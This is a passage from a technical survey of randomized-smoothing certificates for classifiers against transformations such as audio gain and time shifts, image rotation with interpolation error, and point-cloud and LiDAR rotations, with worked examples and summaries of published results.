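A *circular shift* moves every sample in a series by the same number of steps and wraps those that pass the end around to the start. Circular shifts add like angles on a circle, so a smoothed classifier that gives every shift equal probability in its vote is invariant to them. A series of 150 steps has only 150 circular shifts, so a system can run the base classifier on all of them and count the votes exactly. This is impossible for a point cloud, which has infinitely many rotations.

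A real delay pushes samples off the end of the signal rather than wrapping them around to the start. Shifting the samples 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 one place to the right and filling the gap with a zero gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Shifting them back gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, so the 5 is lost.

A longer recording solves this problem. Suppose the base classifier takes one second of sound from a continuous microphone stream, and the attacker can only change where this second begins. The system draws a uniformly random offset of up to 1,600 samples (100 milliseconds) in either direction. As with uniform noise on a rotation angle, class A still wins the vote if the attack moves the start by fewer than 3,201(pA − pB)/2 samples. With pA = 0.976 and pB = 0.024, the certificate covers shifts of up to 1,523 samples, or 95 milliseconds. The method needs 195 milliseconds of extra sound on each side and no interpolation. A short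 search found no published method that votes over random time shifts, speeds or warps, but the search was too brief to rule one out.

Delays by a fraction of a sample are harder. The simplest way to delay a signal by half a sample is to average each sample with the one before it. Applying this twice to 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, while a single delay by one sample gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The interpolation error has Euclidean norm 0.61, for a signal of norm 1. Delaying each frequency separately with a Fourier transform avoids this error except for the component that alternates in sign at every sample, which a half-sample delay erases. The Fourier method also treats the recording as circular, so the problem of lost edges returns.

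For continuous sound only, speeding up by a factor a and then by a factor b is the same as speeding up by ab, so the logarithms of the factors add. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 8 kHz. Speeding it up by 1.25 moves everything above 6.4 kHz past this limit, and slowing it down again does not restore those frequencies. If the base classifier uses only frequencies below 4 kHz, the loss does not affect it as long as the attack and the random change together do not slow the recording below 0.625 times its original speed. Slowing down also pushes the end of a fixed-length clip out of the window.

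Like rotations about arbitrary axes, combined speed changes and time shifts are composable but not additive, even for continuous sound. Delaying a recording by 0.1 seconds and then doubling its speed leaves a delay of 0.05 seconds, while the opposite order leaves a delay of 0.1 seconds.

*Time warping* lets the speed vary within the recording. Applying two smooth warps in turn gives another smooth warp, but most families of warps with few parameters are not closed under composition. One exception measures time from 0 to 1 and replaces t with t^γ, since applying the powers γ and δ in turn gives the power γδ. Warping a sampled signal this way still requires interpolation, and a warp that compresses part of the recording can lose detail there.

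### A certificate for gain

A gain of β decibels (dB) multiplies every sample by 10^(β/20). An increase of 6 dB roughly doubles the samples and a decrease of 6 dB roughly halves them. A gain of γ followed by one of β multiplies them by

10^(γ/20) × 10^(β/20) = 10^((γ+β)/20).

Gains in decibels add, so the proof for rotation about a fixed axis applies unchanged. If the system draws random gains from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ dB, its answer stays the same for any gain change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(pA) dB, up or down.

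For example, if σ = 3 dB and 990 of 1,000 random gains lead to class A, the lower bound on pA is about 0.976, so the radius is 1.98 × 3, or 5.9 dB. The certificate covers every rescaled copy of the recording from about half to about twice the original amplitude.

Adding noise to the individual samples would be a poor way to obtain this guarantee. Doubling a recording's amplitude moves it by its own Euclidean length. For one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second, that length is √16,000, or about 126, times the recording's root-mean-square level (RMS, the usual measure of average amplitude). With the same vote, covering a 5.9 dB change in volume takes noise about 63 times as strong as the recording.

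Digital formats usually store samples between −1 and 1 and clip anything beyond. Clipping by an attacker's gain limits the certificate, because it happens before the system's random gain and destroys information. If the largest sample is 0.5, an attacker can add 6 dB before clipping starts, so the full radius of 5.9 dB holds. If the largest sample is 0.8, clipping starts at 1.9 dB, and the certificate covers gains from −5.9 to +1.9 dB. If a received recording has no sample at the limit, the attacker's gain did not clip it. The system's own random gain can avoid clipping by using numbers without such a limit. The proof still holds if the base classifier clips its input, because that clipping is part of the classifier.

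Scaling every recording to the same RMS before classification also makes a classifier invariant to gain. Apart from the effects of clipping and rounding, its prediction is then the same at every gain, without any voting. However, scaling amplifies the background noise of quiet recordings and removes loudness differences, which the classifier could otherwise use to tell a distant sound from a near one. Smoothing over gain is useful when the system must keep some loudness information.

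### The gain experiment of 2020

Fischer and colleagues tested a gain certificate in an appendix to their paper on image transformations. They used Speech Commands, which contains one-second recordings of 30 spoken commands. Their pipeline converts each recording to a spectrogram and classifies it with a ResNet-50.

Storing a recording with 16 bits per sample rounds every value, so two gains in a row differ slightly from a single combined gain. Fischer and colleagues handle this with two layers of smoothing:

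1. An inner vote adds Gaussian noise to the waveform, which makes its answer stable against any error with a Euclidean length of up to E.
2. An outer vote runs the inner one at many random gains and computes the radius in decibels.

They estimated E as 0.005 for attacks of up to ±3 dB and random gains with σ = 3 dB. The estimate allows up to 5% of the random gains to cause a larger error, and the outer vote subtracts this 5% from pA. With 150 random gains and 400 noisy copies for each, one certificate takes 60,000 network runs, or about 27 seconds.

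The base classifier labelled 93 of 100 recordings correctly. Certified accuracy was 92% at 1 dB, 89% at 2 dB, 83% at 3 dB and 69% at 4 dB. The paper also lists these radii as ±1.12, ±1.26, ±1.41 and ±1.58 dB, but these figures are the amplitude factors for 1, 2, 3 and 4 dB.

Some of these certificates are less reliable than others. The figure for 4 dB lies outside the ±3 dB range for which Fischer and colleagues estimated the error. That radius is also close to the method's maximum, because by their formula even 150 unanimous votes give only about 4.1 dB. More importantly, the error bound held for only about 75% of recordings, so the guarantee may fail for the rest. They also assumed the confidence level of the error estimate instead of computing it.

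Fischer and colleagues then tried to bound the error for each received recording separately, with attacks of up to about 1 dB. The error was at most 0.0055 for 92 of 100 recordings but far larger for the other eight, because clipping had made parts of the signal unrecoverable. They report no certified accuracy for this version.

### Noise drawn directly on the gain factor

Taking logarithms is not the only way to handle parameters that multiply. In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko draw the random factor itself from a Rayleigh distribution, which produces only positive numbers. They scale it so that half the factors are below 1. The probability of a factor below z is then

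F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²).

The proof again looks for the worst base classifier. Suppose that an attacker amplifies the recording by γ > 1. The classifier that loses the most votes returns A for all total gain factors up to a cut-off q, where F(q) = pA. After the attack, the random factor must be below q/γ for the total to stay below q. This has a probability of F(q/γ), which exceeds one half as long as γ < q. The argument for γ < 1 is the same with the directions reversed. With pB = 1 − pA, the certificate covers all factors between

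γ₁ = √(log₂(1/pA)) and γ₂ = √(log₂(1/(1 − pA))).

The table converts these limits into decibels. For comparison, it includes Gaussian noise with σ = 5.6 dB, which has the same standard deviation in decibels as the Rayleigh noise.

| pA | Factors covered | Rayleigh certificate | Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 to 1.15 | −1.3 to +1.2 dB | ±1.4 dB |
| 0.8 | 0.57 to 1.52 | −4.9 to +3.7 dB | ±4.7 dB |
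| 0.9 | 0.39 to 1.82 | −8.2 to +5.2 dB | ±7.1 dB |
| 0.99 | 0.12 to 2.58 | −18.4 to +8.2 dB | ±13.0 dB |

The Rayleigh certificate covers less amplification than the Gaussian one in every row, and more attenuation in every row except the first. This could suit audio, where clipping already limits how much amplification a certificate can cover. But the system must then recognize very quiet recordings, and the same network may not reach the same pA under both kinds of noise. The spread of the Rayleigh noise in decibels is also fixed, because rescaling the distribution shifts every random gain by the same number of decibels, whereas the σ of Gaussian noise can be chosen freely.

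Muravev and Petiushko give volume as an example of a multiplicative parameter, but they tested only images and left audio to future work. Their main experiment uses gamma correction, which raises each pixel value between 0 and 1 to a power γ. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, Rayleigh noise gave better certificates for small values of γ than Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise, in line with the table. In another test, the smoothed classifier was about as robust to actual changes in γ as an unsmoothed classifier trained on the same changes. Smoothing added a proof of robustness but required more computation.

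Image contrast, which multiplies every pixel value by a factor, is a closer match to gain. Korzh and colleagues used log-normal noise to certify 68% of ImageNet test images for factors from 0.6 to 1.4. They list the same 68% for Muravev and Petiushko's method. In audio, these factors would correspond to gains from −4.4 to +2.9 dB.

Rounding matters more for these images than for audio. With 8 bits per colour value, Muravev and Petiushko had to allow for errors of 0.18 to 0.22, compared with 0.005 in the 16-bit audio experiment, and certified accuracy fell markedly. They also tried shrinking and enlarging images, which is the closest equivalent to changing a recording's speed. Even for high-resolution images, the interpolation error was too large for two-layer smoothing to maintain satisfactory accuracy.

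### Noise on the waveform, on features or before processing

Most audio certificates use Gaussian noise on a list of numbers, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The difficulty is that an audio system represents the same sound in several ways. It may rescale the waveform and convert it into *log-mel features*, the logarithms of the sound's energy in a set of frequency bands, measured over many short frames. The guarantee depends on the representation that receives the noise, as Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, explain. They distinguish three procedures:

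- *Noise on the waveform* certifies the answer for every waveform within a Euclidean distance R of the original.
- *Noise on the features* certifies it for every set of features within some distance of the original features. This distance does not translate into a distance between waveforms. In a nearly silent frame, for example, a tiny sound can change the logarithm of the energy a lot.
- *Noise on the waveform followed by processing*, such as clipping, again covers waveforms within R. But the guarantee now belongs to a classifier that includes the processing step, which may behave differently from the original one.

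Park and colleagues compared these procedures on a 12-class version of Speech Commands, with recordings cut to one second, and on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, with recordings cut to five seconds. They scaled every recording to the same RMS. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001. The table gives the results for noise on the waveform. Certified accuracy here counts every correct answer with a radius above zero. The last column shows how far the radius is below the length of the recording, so a lower number means a stronger certificate.

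| Recordings | σ | Certified accuracy | Median radius | Recording relative to radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.1% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 0.0080 | 91.0 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.5% | 0.0640 | 72.9 dB |

The median radius is the same for both collections because it is the largest that 10,000 votes can certify, about 3.2σ. The vote on the median recording was therefore unanimous. Accuracy on Speech Commands hardly fell as the noise grew. Stronger noise would probably have certified larger changes.

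The 7 dB gap between the collections comes from the length of the clips. All the recordings have the same average level, but those in ESC-50 are five times longer, which raises their total energy by 7 dB. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to different waveform energies. Their general point, that a radius means little without the size of the signal, still holds.

These certificates do not usefully cover the transformations in the first table of this section. The reported ratios imply an RMS of 1, so a one-second recording, treated as a vector, has a Euclidean length of about 126. A radius of 0.064 allows a gain change of only 0.004 dB. Shifting a pure 100 Hz tone by one sample, a sixteenth of a millisecond, moves it about 78 times this radius. Park and colleagues recommend adding noise to the waveform for several threats, including gain, but adding noise to the gain itself is far better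 suited to that threat.

With noise of σ = 0.02, certified accuracy on ESC-50 was 68.4% when the noise was added to the log-mel features and 65.5% when it was added to the waveform. On Speech Commands, the figures were 91.6% and 92.1%. These results don't show which system is more robust, because 0.02 means something different in each representation and the certificates cover different attacks.

Clipping after adding noise lowered certified accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1% on Speech Commands and from 68.7% to 53.7% on ESC-50, at σ = 0.0025. Park and colleagues also found that clipping increased the distance between the network's input and the clean waveform to 272 times the magnitude of the noise on Speech Commands and 231 times on ESC-50.

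Most of this effect comes from clipping the speech itself rather than the noise. At an RMS of 1, ordinary speech has many samples beyond ±1, so clipping would heavily distort even a clean recording. On Speech Commands, the part it removes has a norm about 68% that of the signal. At this noise level, clipping would make almost no difference in a system that keeps its recordings well within the limits.

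Scaling the peak after adding the noise produced even larger factors, about 351 for both collections. These factors are consistent with scaling the peak to 1, which would shrink a typical recording to about an eighth of its amplitude. They do not fit the printed formula, which restores the clean recording's peak and would leave such weak noise almost unchanged. The code may therefore differ from the formula, or the formula may contain an error.

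Park and colleagues recommend reporting, with every audio certificate, which representation received the noise, how the system sets the gain, the radius in absolute terms and relative to the signal, and any processing after the noise. They also list two earlier papers that extended smoothing, one by Olivier and Raj in 2021 on speech recognition and one by Korzh and others in 2025 on speaker recognition. According to its title, the speaker-recognition paper's certificates cover only additive perturbations.

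### Added noise on time series

In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) also add Gaussian noise to the values of a time series. Their certificate bounds the total Euclidean change to the series and does not treat a shift or a change of speed as a transformation. They found that ordinary smoothing gave only modest certificates on some datasets because the vote was too divided.

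A known remedy is to train several networks and average their outputs before each vote, but this multiplies the training time. Dong and colleagues train a single network and obtain the variety from *masks*, random patterns that set some time steps to zero:

1. During training, each series receives Gaussian noise and a new random mask.
2. Before certification, the system draws m masks and keeps them fixed for all inputs.
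3. For each of n noisy copies of a series, the network processes all m masked versions. The average of its outputs decides one vote.
4. The n votes give bounds on pA and pB, and these give a radius.

Training takes about 1/m of the time needed to train m separate networks, but certification still takes m × n network runs. Averaging helps by reducing the variance of the outputs. If the outputs for different masks have correlation ζ, the variance falls to (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m of its original value. With ζ = 0.5, five masks reduce it to 60%, and no number of masks can reduce it below 50%.

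Dong and colleagues tested convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks on the UCR archive, a standard collection of time-series datasets. They report that, for the convolutional and attention-based models, the masks clearly improved on a single network and matched or exceeded the results of separately trained networks.

Dong and colleagues could certify larger radii from the same votes. They compute the radius with an older formula based on Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives about 1.03σ, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 1.28σ. Dong and colleagues also write that the theorem applies only if the masks stay fixed. This is stricter than necessary, because the Gaussian theorem also holds for a base classifier with its own independent randomness, as long as the vote estimates the probability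 of each class.

Even a large certified radius for added noise does not cover small shifts in time. For example, if a series of 150 steps contains three cycles of a sine wave and has a standard deviation of 1, shifting it by one step changes it by 1.54 in ℓ2 norm. With noise of σ = 0.5, half as strong as the signal, and pA = 0.976, the certified radius is 0.99, which is too small to cover that shift.

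Dong and colleagues also cite work that applies smoothing to forecasting, by Yoon and others (2022) on single series and by Liu and others (2023) on several series at once. Because a forecast has no class label, a certificate must instead bound how far an attack can move the predicted values or their distribution.

### Statistics and distances instead of parameters

Some methods define the allowed attack by its effect on the series instead of specifying a transformation. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) uses statistics such as the mean of each channel. It adds random noise with a shifted mean and finds the largest shift δ that leaves the prediction unchanged. The stated guarantee is that the prediction stays the same for any attacked series whose channel means differ from the original means by at most δ. A lemma extends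 this guarantee to other statistics.

Taken literally, this guarantee cannot be true for a useful classifier. A flat line and a large oscillation can have the same mean, so the classifier would have to give both the same answer. The certificate can make sense only if the attack meets further conditions, such as resembling the noise in the test.

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how much material has to move, and how far, to turn one series into another. Moving a spike of height 1 by one step gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 and moving it by ten steps gives 10, while the Euclidean distance is √2 in both cases. A certificate based on the Wasserstein distance therefore treats a short shift as a smaller attack than a long one. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts such a certificate from images to time series and uses it as a defence to test its own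 attack. The method represents a change as flows between positions and certifies a limit on the sum of their absolute values. Shifting the whole series by one step moves all of its material, so even this may exceed the certified limit.

*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) accounts for changes in timing more directly. It aligns two series by repeating values in either one, then adds up the remaining differences. The sequences 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 have a DTW distance of zero, because repeating zeros lines up the two spikes. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) aims to provide certificates in DTW distance for anomaly detection.

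The DTW distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance, since DTW can always use the alignment without pauses. A DTW certificate therefore covers at least as many attacks as a Euclidean certificate of the same radius. Without a limit on the pauses, it may cover too many. The spike in the example can move to any of the three middle positions without adding any DTW distance, so any certificate with a positive radius requires the same answer for all three. If a detector must detect late events, a useful certificate has to limit how far the alignment can stretch.

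## What the image grid adds, and what real scanners bring back

Rotating a point cloud twice about one axis gives the same coordinates as rotating it once by the total angle, and the certificate for noise on the angle depends on this. The rule fails for images, because each rotation requires estimating new pixel values on a fixed grid. It also fails for a point cloud if the object turns before the scan, because the scanner then measures different points.

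### A pixel that does not come back

An example 3×3 image has pixel centres at whole-number coordinates from −1 to 1. Every pixel is black (0) except a white one (1) at (1, 0), just right of the centre. To rotate the image by an angle γ, software turns each pixel position in the new image back by γ and reads the old image there. That position usually lies between four pixels, and *bilinear interpolation* averages them, giving nearer pixels more weight. Anything outside the image counts as black.

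The table shows the image after a rotation of 45° and after a second rotation of −45°.

| Pixel | Original | Rotated by 45° | Rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rotating the image and then rotating it back leaves the white pixel with only 38% of its brightness. The interpolation error is the difference between T_β(T_γ(x)) and T_{β+γ}(x), where T_γ is rotation by γ with resampling. Here β is −γ, so T_{β+γ}(x) is the original image. The error has a Euclidean length of 0.65, compared with 1 for the original image.

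Blurring causes most of this error, and the border adds to the loss. On a larger grid, the pixel at (2, 0) would have received a brightness of 0.20 in the second rotation, but the 3×3 image has no such pixel. The value of 0.38 at (1, 0) would be the same on any grid.

A deployed system receives the rotated image x′ = T_γ(x), and a certificate around x′ covers the images T_β(x′). These usually do not include the original, so the certificate does not apply to it. Suppose a base classifier returns "sharp" if any pixel is brighter than 0.6, and "blurred" otherwise. The rotated image in the table has no such pixel, and averaging cannot create one, so every further rotation also gets "blurred". With σ = 20°, 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of 49°, more than the 45° of the attack. But on the original image, every random rotation of less than about 21° leaves a pixel brighter than 0.6, and "sharp"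 wins with about 70% of the vote.

An offline certificate for the clean image has the same gap. The Gaussian proof applies to a vote over T_{β+γ}(x), but the system votes over T_β(T_γ(x)).

### Absorbing the error with a second layer of noise

In 2020, Fischer and colleagues closed this gap with the two layers of smoothing they also applied to audio. For images, the inner vote runs over pixel noise and the outer vote over random angles. Let E be an upper bound on the length of the interpolation error that holds for every allowed attack and nearly every random angle. If the inner vote has a certified radius of at least E, it gives the same answer whether the image is rotated twice or once by the total angle. The outer vote then gives a certified radius in degrees.

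The inner layer makes the method slow. Certifying one photograph took 50 random angles with 2,500 noisy copies each, or 125,000 network runs and about 100 seconds. Even if all 50 outer votes agree, the certified radius at σ = 30° is only about 37°.

The pixel noise must also be strong enough for the certified radius to reach E. Even 2,500 unanimous inner votes certify a radius of at most 1.34 at σ = 0.5 and the confidence level used. This is probably why Fischer and colleagues raised σ to 0.55 for their largest error bound, E = 1.35. At that σ, about 99.3% of the noisy copies must be assigned the same class.

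Two preprocessing steps reduce E. A circular mask hides the corners, where rotation loses content, and a slight blur removes the fine detail that interpolation distorts most. Both steps are part of the classifier, so they do not weaken the guarantee.

### Three ways to bound the error

The value of E, and what the certificate guarantees, depend on which images the bound has to cover.

*A bound estimated from data* uses one E for all images. Fischer and colleagues measure the error on 1,000 training images, choose a slightly larger E and test how often it holds. In a typical setting, it holds for at least 99% of images, with 99.9% confidence. Because E does not depend on the image, a deployed system can use it for an image that an attacker has already rotated. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the system correctly classified 91 of 100 attacked images and certified that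 each had the same class as its original. The bound may be wrong for up to 1% of images, without any sign of it.

A bound for each clean test image can be much smaller than one that covers 99% of images. On ImageNet, the average E is 0.86 with per-image bounds, compared with 1.35 for the 99% bound. But computing a per-image bound requires the clean image, so it supports only the offline guarantee.

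*A bound for each received image* is the only one that covers the image the system received without relying on other images. The system has to consider every original that could have produced x′. Each received pixel is a weighted average of up to four original ones. If a received pixel has the value 0.9 and one original pixel contributed 80% of the weight, that original pixel must be at least (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875, because the others lie between 0 and 1. The system computes such limits for a small range of attack angles at a time, combines the limits from neighbouring pixels and repeats the process with the narrower ranges of pixel values. If the limits for a pixel contradict each other, the attacker cannot have used an angle in that range of angles.

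The system then computes the largest interpolation error that any remaining original could produce. On MNIST, with rotations of up to ±10°, the smoothed classifier was correct on 82% of attacked images, and for 81% the system could certify that the original had the same class. Bounding the error took 0.26 seconds per image, and the two-layer vote took 25 seconds. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, the classifier was correct on 75% of attacked images, and the system could certify 59%. The per-image method loses more precision than the other two because its limits on the original pixels can be loose, which raises E.

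### The 2020 results

On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with ten broad classes, Fischer and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 50% for rotations up to ±30°, using E = 1.35 estimated from data. Certified accuracy was 56% at ±20°, 62% at ±10° and 64% at 0°. The base classifier's ordinary accuracy was 78%, so half of the 28-point drop at ±30° is already present at 0°, where the certificate covers no rotation.

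Certified accuracy depends heavily on the error bound E. With E = 1.20, which holds for 97% of images instead of 99%, certified accuracy at ±30° rises to 61%.

For small images, Fischer and colleagues bound the error over all attack angles by computing the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take. This was too slow for the large photographs, so they used the largest error among 10 random attack angles. Strictly, the certificate for large photographs therefore covers only attackers who try a few random angles, although Fischer and colleagues report that the two methods give similar values. The figures here are from the corrected version of the paper, because a code error affected the results in the conference version.

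In practice, ignoring the interpolation error seems to do little harm. Fischer and colleagues also tested smoothing over angles alone, without pixel noise or a certificate. They attacked each image with the worst of 100 random rotations up to ±30°. On ImageNet, smoothing raised accuracy from 56% to 76%, which matches the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it raised accuracy from 26% to 85%. The pixel noise is needed to make the proof valid, and it accounts for much of the lost accuracy.

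Hao and colleagues absorb the part that does not compose in a different place. They train a network to imitate the transformation, by encoding the image and the parameter separately, adding the two codes and decoding the sum into an image. Smoothing then adds noise to the parameter and also to the summed code. As in their theorem for composable families, they divide the radius by a factor, which is now

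M = max √(1 + ‖D‖²),

where D measures how differently a small change in the attack and a small change in the noise affect the code. The method works for transformations without a usable formula, such as zoom blur, but the proof applies to the imitation, so it also needs a limit on how far the imitation differs from the real transformation.

### Where image rotation stands in 2026

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a deterministic verification method that encloses each pixel's brightness between two straight lines that depend on the angle, much as 3DCertify does for coordinates. Super-DeepG computes the brightness at a few sample angles and finds the best line below these samples. It then lowers the line by the most that the brightness could drop between samples, given a limit on how fast the brightness can change. It finds the upper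 line in the same way.

DeepG, the older method for images, found the lines with a general optimization program and searched for the lowest point step by step. Super-DeepG replaces both steps with formulas that a GPU evaluates for all pixels at once. Certifying an image of a digit for rotations up to ±30° takes 0.4 seconds with Super-DeepG and 211 seconds with DeepG, which had to run on a CPU.

A verifier never rotates the image twice, so the interpolation error does not arise, but resampling makes the bounds looser. In the 3×3 example, rotating by θ gives the white pixel a brightness of cos θ × (1 − |sin θ|) and moves a point at (1, 0) to an x-coordinate of cos θ. Over ±10°, the brightness changes by 0.19 and the coordinate by 0.015. The brightness curve also has a kink wherever the position being read crosses from one group of four pixels to the next, and straight-line bounds fit kinks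 badly. Shorter intervals give tighter bounds, and Super-DeepG splits these ranges into pieces of 1° or less. Verifiers that pass bounds through each step of the image transformation often end up with bounds that are uninformative, as *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes about Semantify-NN.

The table compares certified accuracy in percent. The two smoothing columns use 50 random angles, except on MNIST, where Fischer and colleagues used 200.

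| Images | Rotation | Smoothing, 2020, E from data | Smoothing, 2020, E per test image | Super-DeepG, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 85 | 90 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 28 | 37 | 65 |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | – | – | 18 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ±30° | 50 | – | – |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 6 | 11 | – |

On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified all 98 correctly classified images in a sample of 100. On CIFAR-10, its network classified 74% of images correctly, compared with 56% for the smoothing method's base classifier, so the difference between the networks explains part of the gap. TinyImageNet photographs are only 64×64 pixels, and the 18% is for a network without special training for rotations. Only the smoothing columns include full-size photographs.

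The 2020 figures understate what smoothing could reach today. With 200 random angles and four times as much computation, the extra votes alone raise the 11% on ImageNet to 16%. *TSS* instead covers the range of angles with many small certificates for pixel noise, as the TPC paper does for general rotation.

### What belongs to the grid and what does not

The table separates the difficulties of images from those of point clouds whose coordinates the system receives directly.

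| Difficulty | Images | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Values between grid positions | every rotation except quarter turns | none |
| Content lost at the border | yes | none |
| Parameters that do not add | rotation combined with shifting | rotation about any axis |
| Two steps that leave the family | zoom blur, pixelation | tapering |
| Network runs for one fixed-axis certificate | 125,000 for a photograph | 1,000 |

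The image grid causes only the difficulties in the first two rows, so the others remain without it. Resampled audio also has the first two difficulties. A grid of rotations by up to 15° about any axis can take far more runs than the two-layer method for images.

The image border matters even when the resampling is handled correctly. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verify networks against small movements of a camera viewing a flat surface, such as a road sign. If the camera turns sideways, part of the new view lies outside the old image, and the software has to fill it. For turns of up to 2.5°, they certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images with a black filling and 42% when the filling repeated or mirrored the pixels near the edge. At 5°, the figure was between 7% and 9% for every filling. A point cloud has no such border to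 fill.

These camera rotations also change the perspective, and the certificates are much weaker than for rotations within the image plane. On MNIST, the share of images certified fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified only 1% of test images against rotations of 1°.

The repair for images could also work for tapering, because composing two tapers leaves a z² term that plays the same role as the interpolation error. Certifying tapers up to ±0.1 for a cloud of 64 points with 1,000 unanimous outer votes requires a σ of about 0.04. The bound E is then about 0.04 for all but 0.1% of the random tapers, which is small enough for moderate coordinate noise to handle. For tapers up to ±0.5, E rises to about 1, which is too large for coordinate noise. The grid needs only 17 votes for this range, so it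 is the better choice for tapering.

### When the object turns before the scan

The exact certificate for z-rotation applies to an attacker who rotates the stored points. A scanner captures only the surfaces that face it, so scanning a rotated object produces a different cloud.

Suppose a car, simplified to a box 2 metres wide and 4 metres long, stands with its rear 10 metres in front of a laser scanner. The scanner sends out a beam every 0.2°, so neighbouring beams are 3.5 cm apart when they reach the car. One horizontal sweep hits the rear at about 57 points. If the car turns by 30° about its centre, about 45 beams hit the rear and 44 hit one side. The first scan had no points on that side, so rotating the first cloud cannot produce about half of the points in the new scan.

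The point density also changes. Along the rear, the points are now about 4.4 cm apart on average instead of 3.5 cm, and along the side they are about 9 cm apart. Even where both scans cover the same surface, the beams land on different spots, so the new points are not rotated copies of the old ones. This resembles the interpolation error because the beams' fixed directions act as a grid.

The two clouds may also contain different numbers of points. The Euclidean distance between them is then undefined, so neither coordinate smoothing nor the two-layer repair applies without a rule for matching the points.

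Turning the scanner rotates the point cloud almost exactly, unlike turning the object. A scanner that rotates about its own centre still measures the same surfaces from the same place. The only differences are where the beams land and which parts of the scene enter or leave the field of view. Cameras behave similarly. Durand and colleagues point out that when a camera turns about its own centre, the formula for the new image holds for any scene, but if the camera moves to another place, it holds only for a flat surface. Chu and colleagues' attacker tilts the sensor, so the cloud rotates almost exactly, which would not happen if the attacker turned the object.

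Benchmarks do not test this difference. The points in ModelNet40 come from complete computer models, so every side of the object is present at every angle. ScanObjectNN contains real scans, but the certificates for it cover rotations of the stored scan, not new scans of the rotated object.

### Voxels and preprocessing

Many detectors for laser scans first perform *voxelization*, which divides space into small cubes and summarizes the points in each. If a system keeps only the cubes and rotates them later, it must fit the rotated data to a grid again, as with images. Suppose a flat grid has cells of width 1 whose centres have whole-number coordinates. A point at (2, 0), rotated by 45°, lands at (1.41, 1.41), in the cell centred at (1, 1). Rotating that centre back gives (1.41, 0), which is in the cell at (1, 0), not the original cell at (2, 0). A point that starts at (1, 0) also lands in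 the cell at (1, 1) after the 45° rotation, so the grid no longer distinguishes the two points.

The remedy is to apply the random rotation to the points and voxelize afterwards. Voxelization is then part of the base classifier, which can be any function, so the exact certificate holds. This works only if the system receives the raw points and the attack happens before voxelization.

The same rule applies to centring, rescaling and choosing a subset of points. For rotation, a system can do these steps before or after the random transformation, because a cloud's centre rotates with the cloud and the largest distance from the centre stays the same.

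The order of tapering and twisting matters. A taper of 0.5 moves a point at height 0.6 from a distance of 0.8 from the axis to 1.04. The point is now 1.20 from the centre, so a second preprocessing step has to shrink the cloud by at least this factor to fit it into the unit ball, and the point's height falls to 0.5. A twist of 20° then turns the point by 10° instead of 12°. Recentring after a taper or a twist can also shift the axis.

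Whether subsampling works with a transformation depends on how the system chooses the points. Choosing them at random, regardless of position, works with any transformation. *Farthest-point sampling* repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. Rotation preserves all distances, so the method chooses the same points if it starts from the same one. A twist or taper changes the distances and may change which points are chosen.

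A system can avoid these problems by applying the random transformation first and leaving all preprocessing to the base classifier. For twisting, the attacker and the system must still use the same axis, which the system cannot guarantee if the attacker's axis is unknown.

### A certificate for a turning car

A short search found one certificate that covers new scans of a rotated object. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include all three from the TPC paper, certifies detectors that locate the car ahead from a camera image, a laser scan (LiDAR) or both. It uses the CARLA driving simulator to turn the car by up to 30° in either direction and record it at each angle, so the data include surfaces that come into view as the car turns.

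A deployed system cannot turn the car ahead and scan it again, so Huang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the pixels and point coordinates instead of the angle. They cover the range of angles with a grid in steps of 0.1°. Each step takes 1,000 noisy copies, so certifying one scene takes about 600,000 runs of the detector. The certificates hold with 95% confidence.

A detector returns numbers instead of a class: a confidence score, and the position, size and direction of a box around the car. The smoothed detector returns the median of each number over the noisy copies. For angles between the grid steps, the guaranteed confidence is the lowest value that the q-th percentile takes anywhere on the grid, where

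q = Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).

Mx and Mp are the covering errors for the image and the point cloud, and σx and σp are the corresponding noise levels, both 0.25 for rotation. If both covering errors are 0.1, q is about 0.29, so the guarantee uses the 29th percentile instead of the median. The same formula, with a plus sign for the upper limits, gives a range for each number that describes the box.

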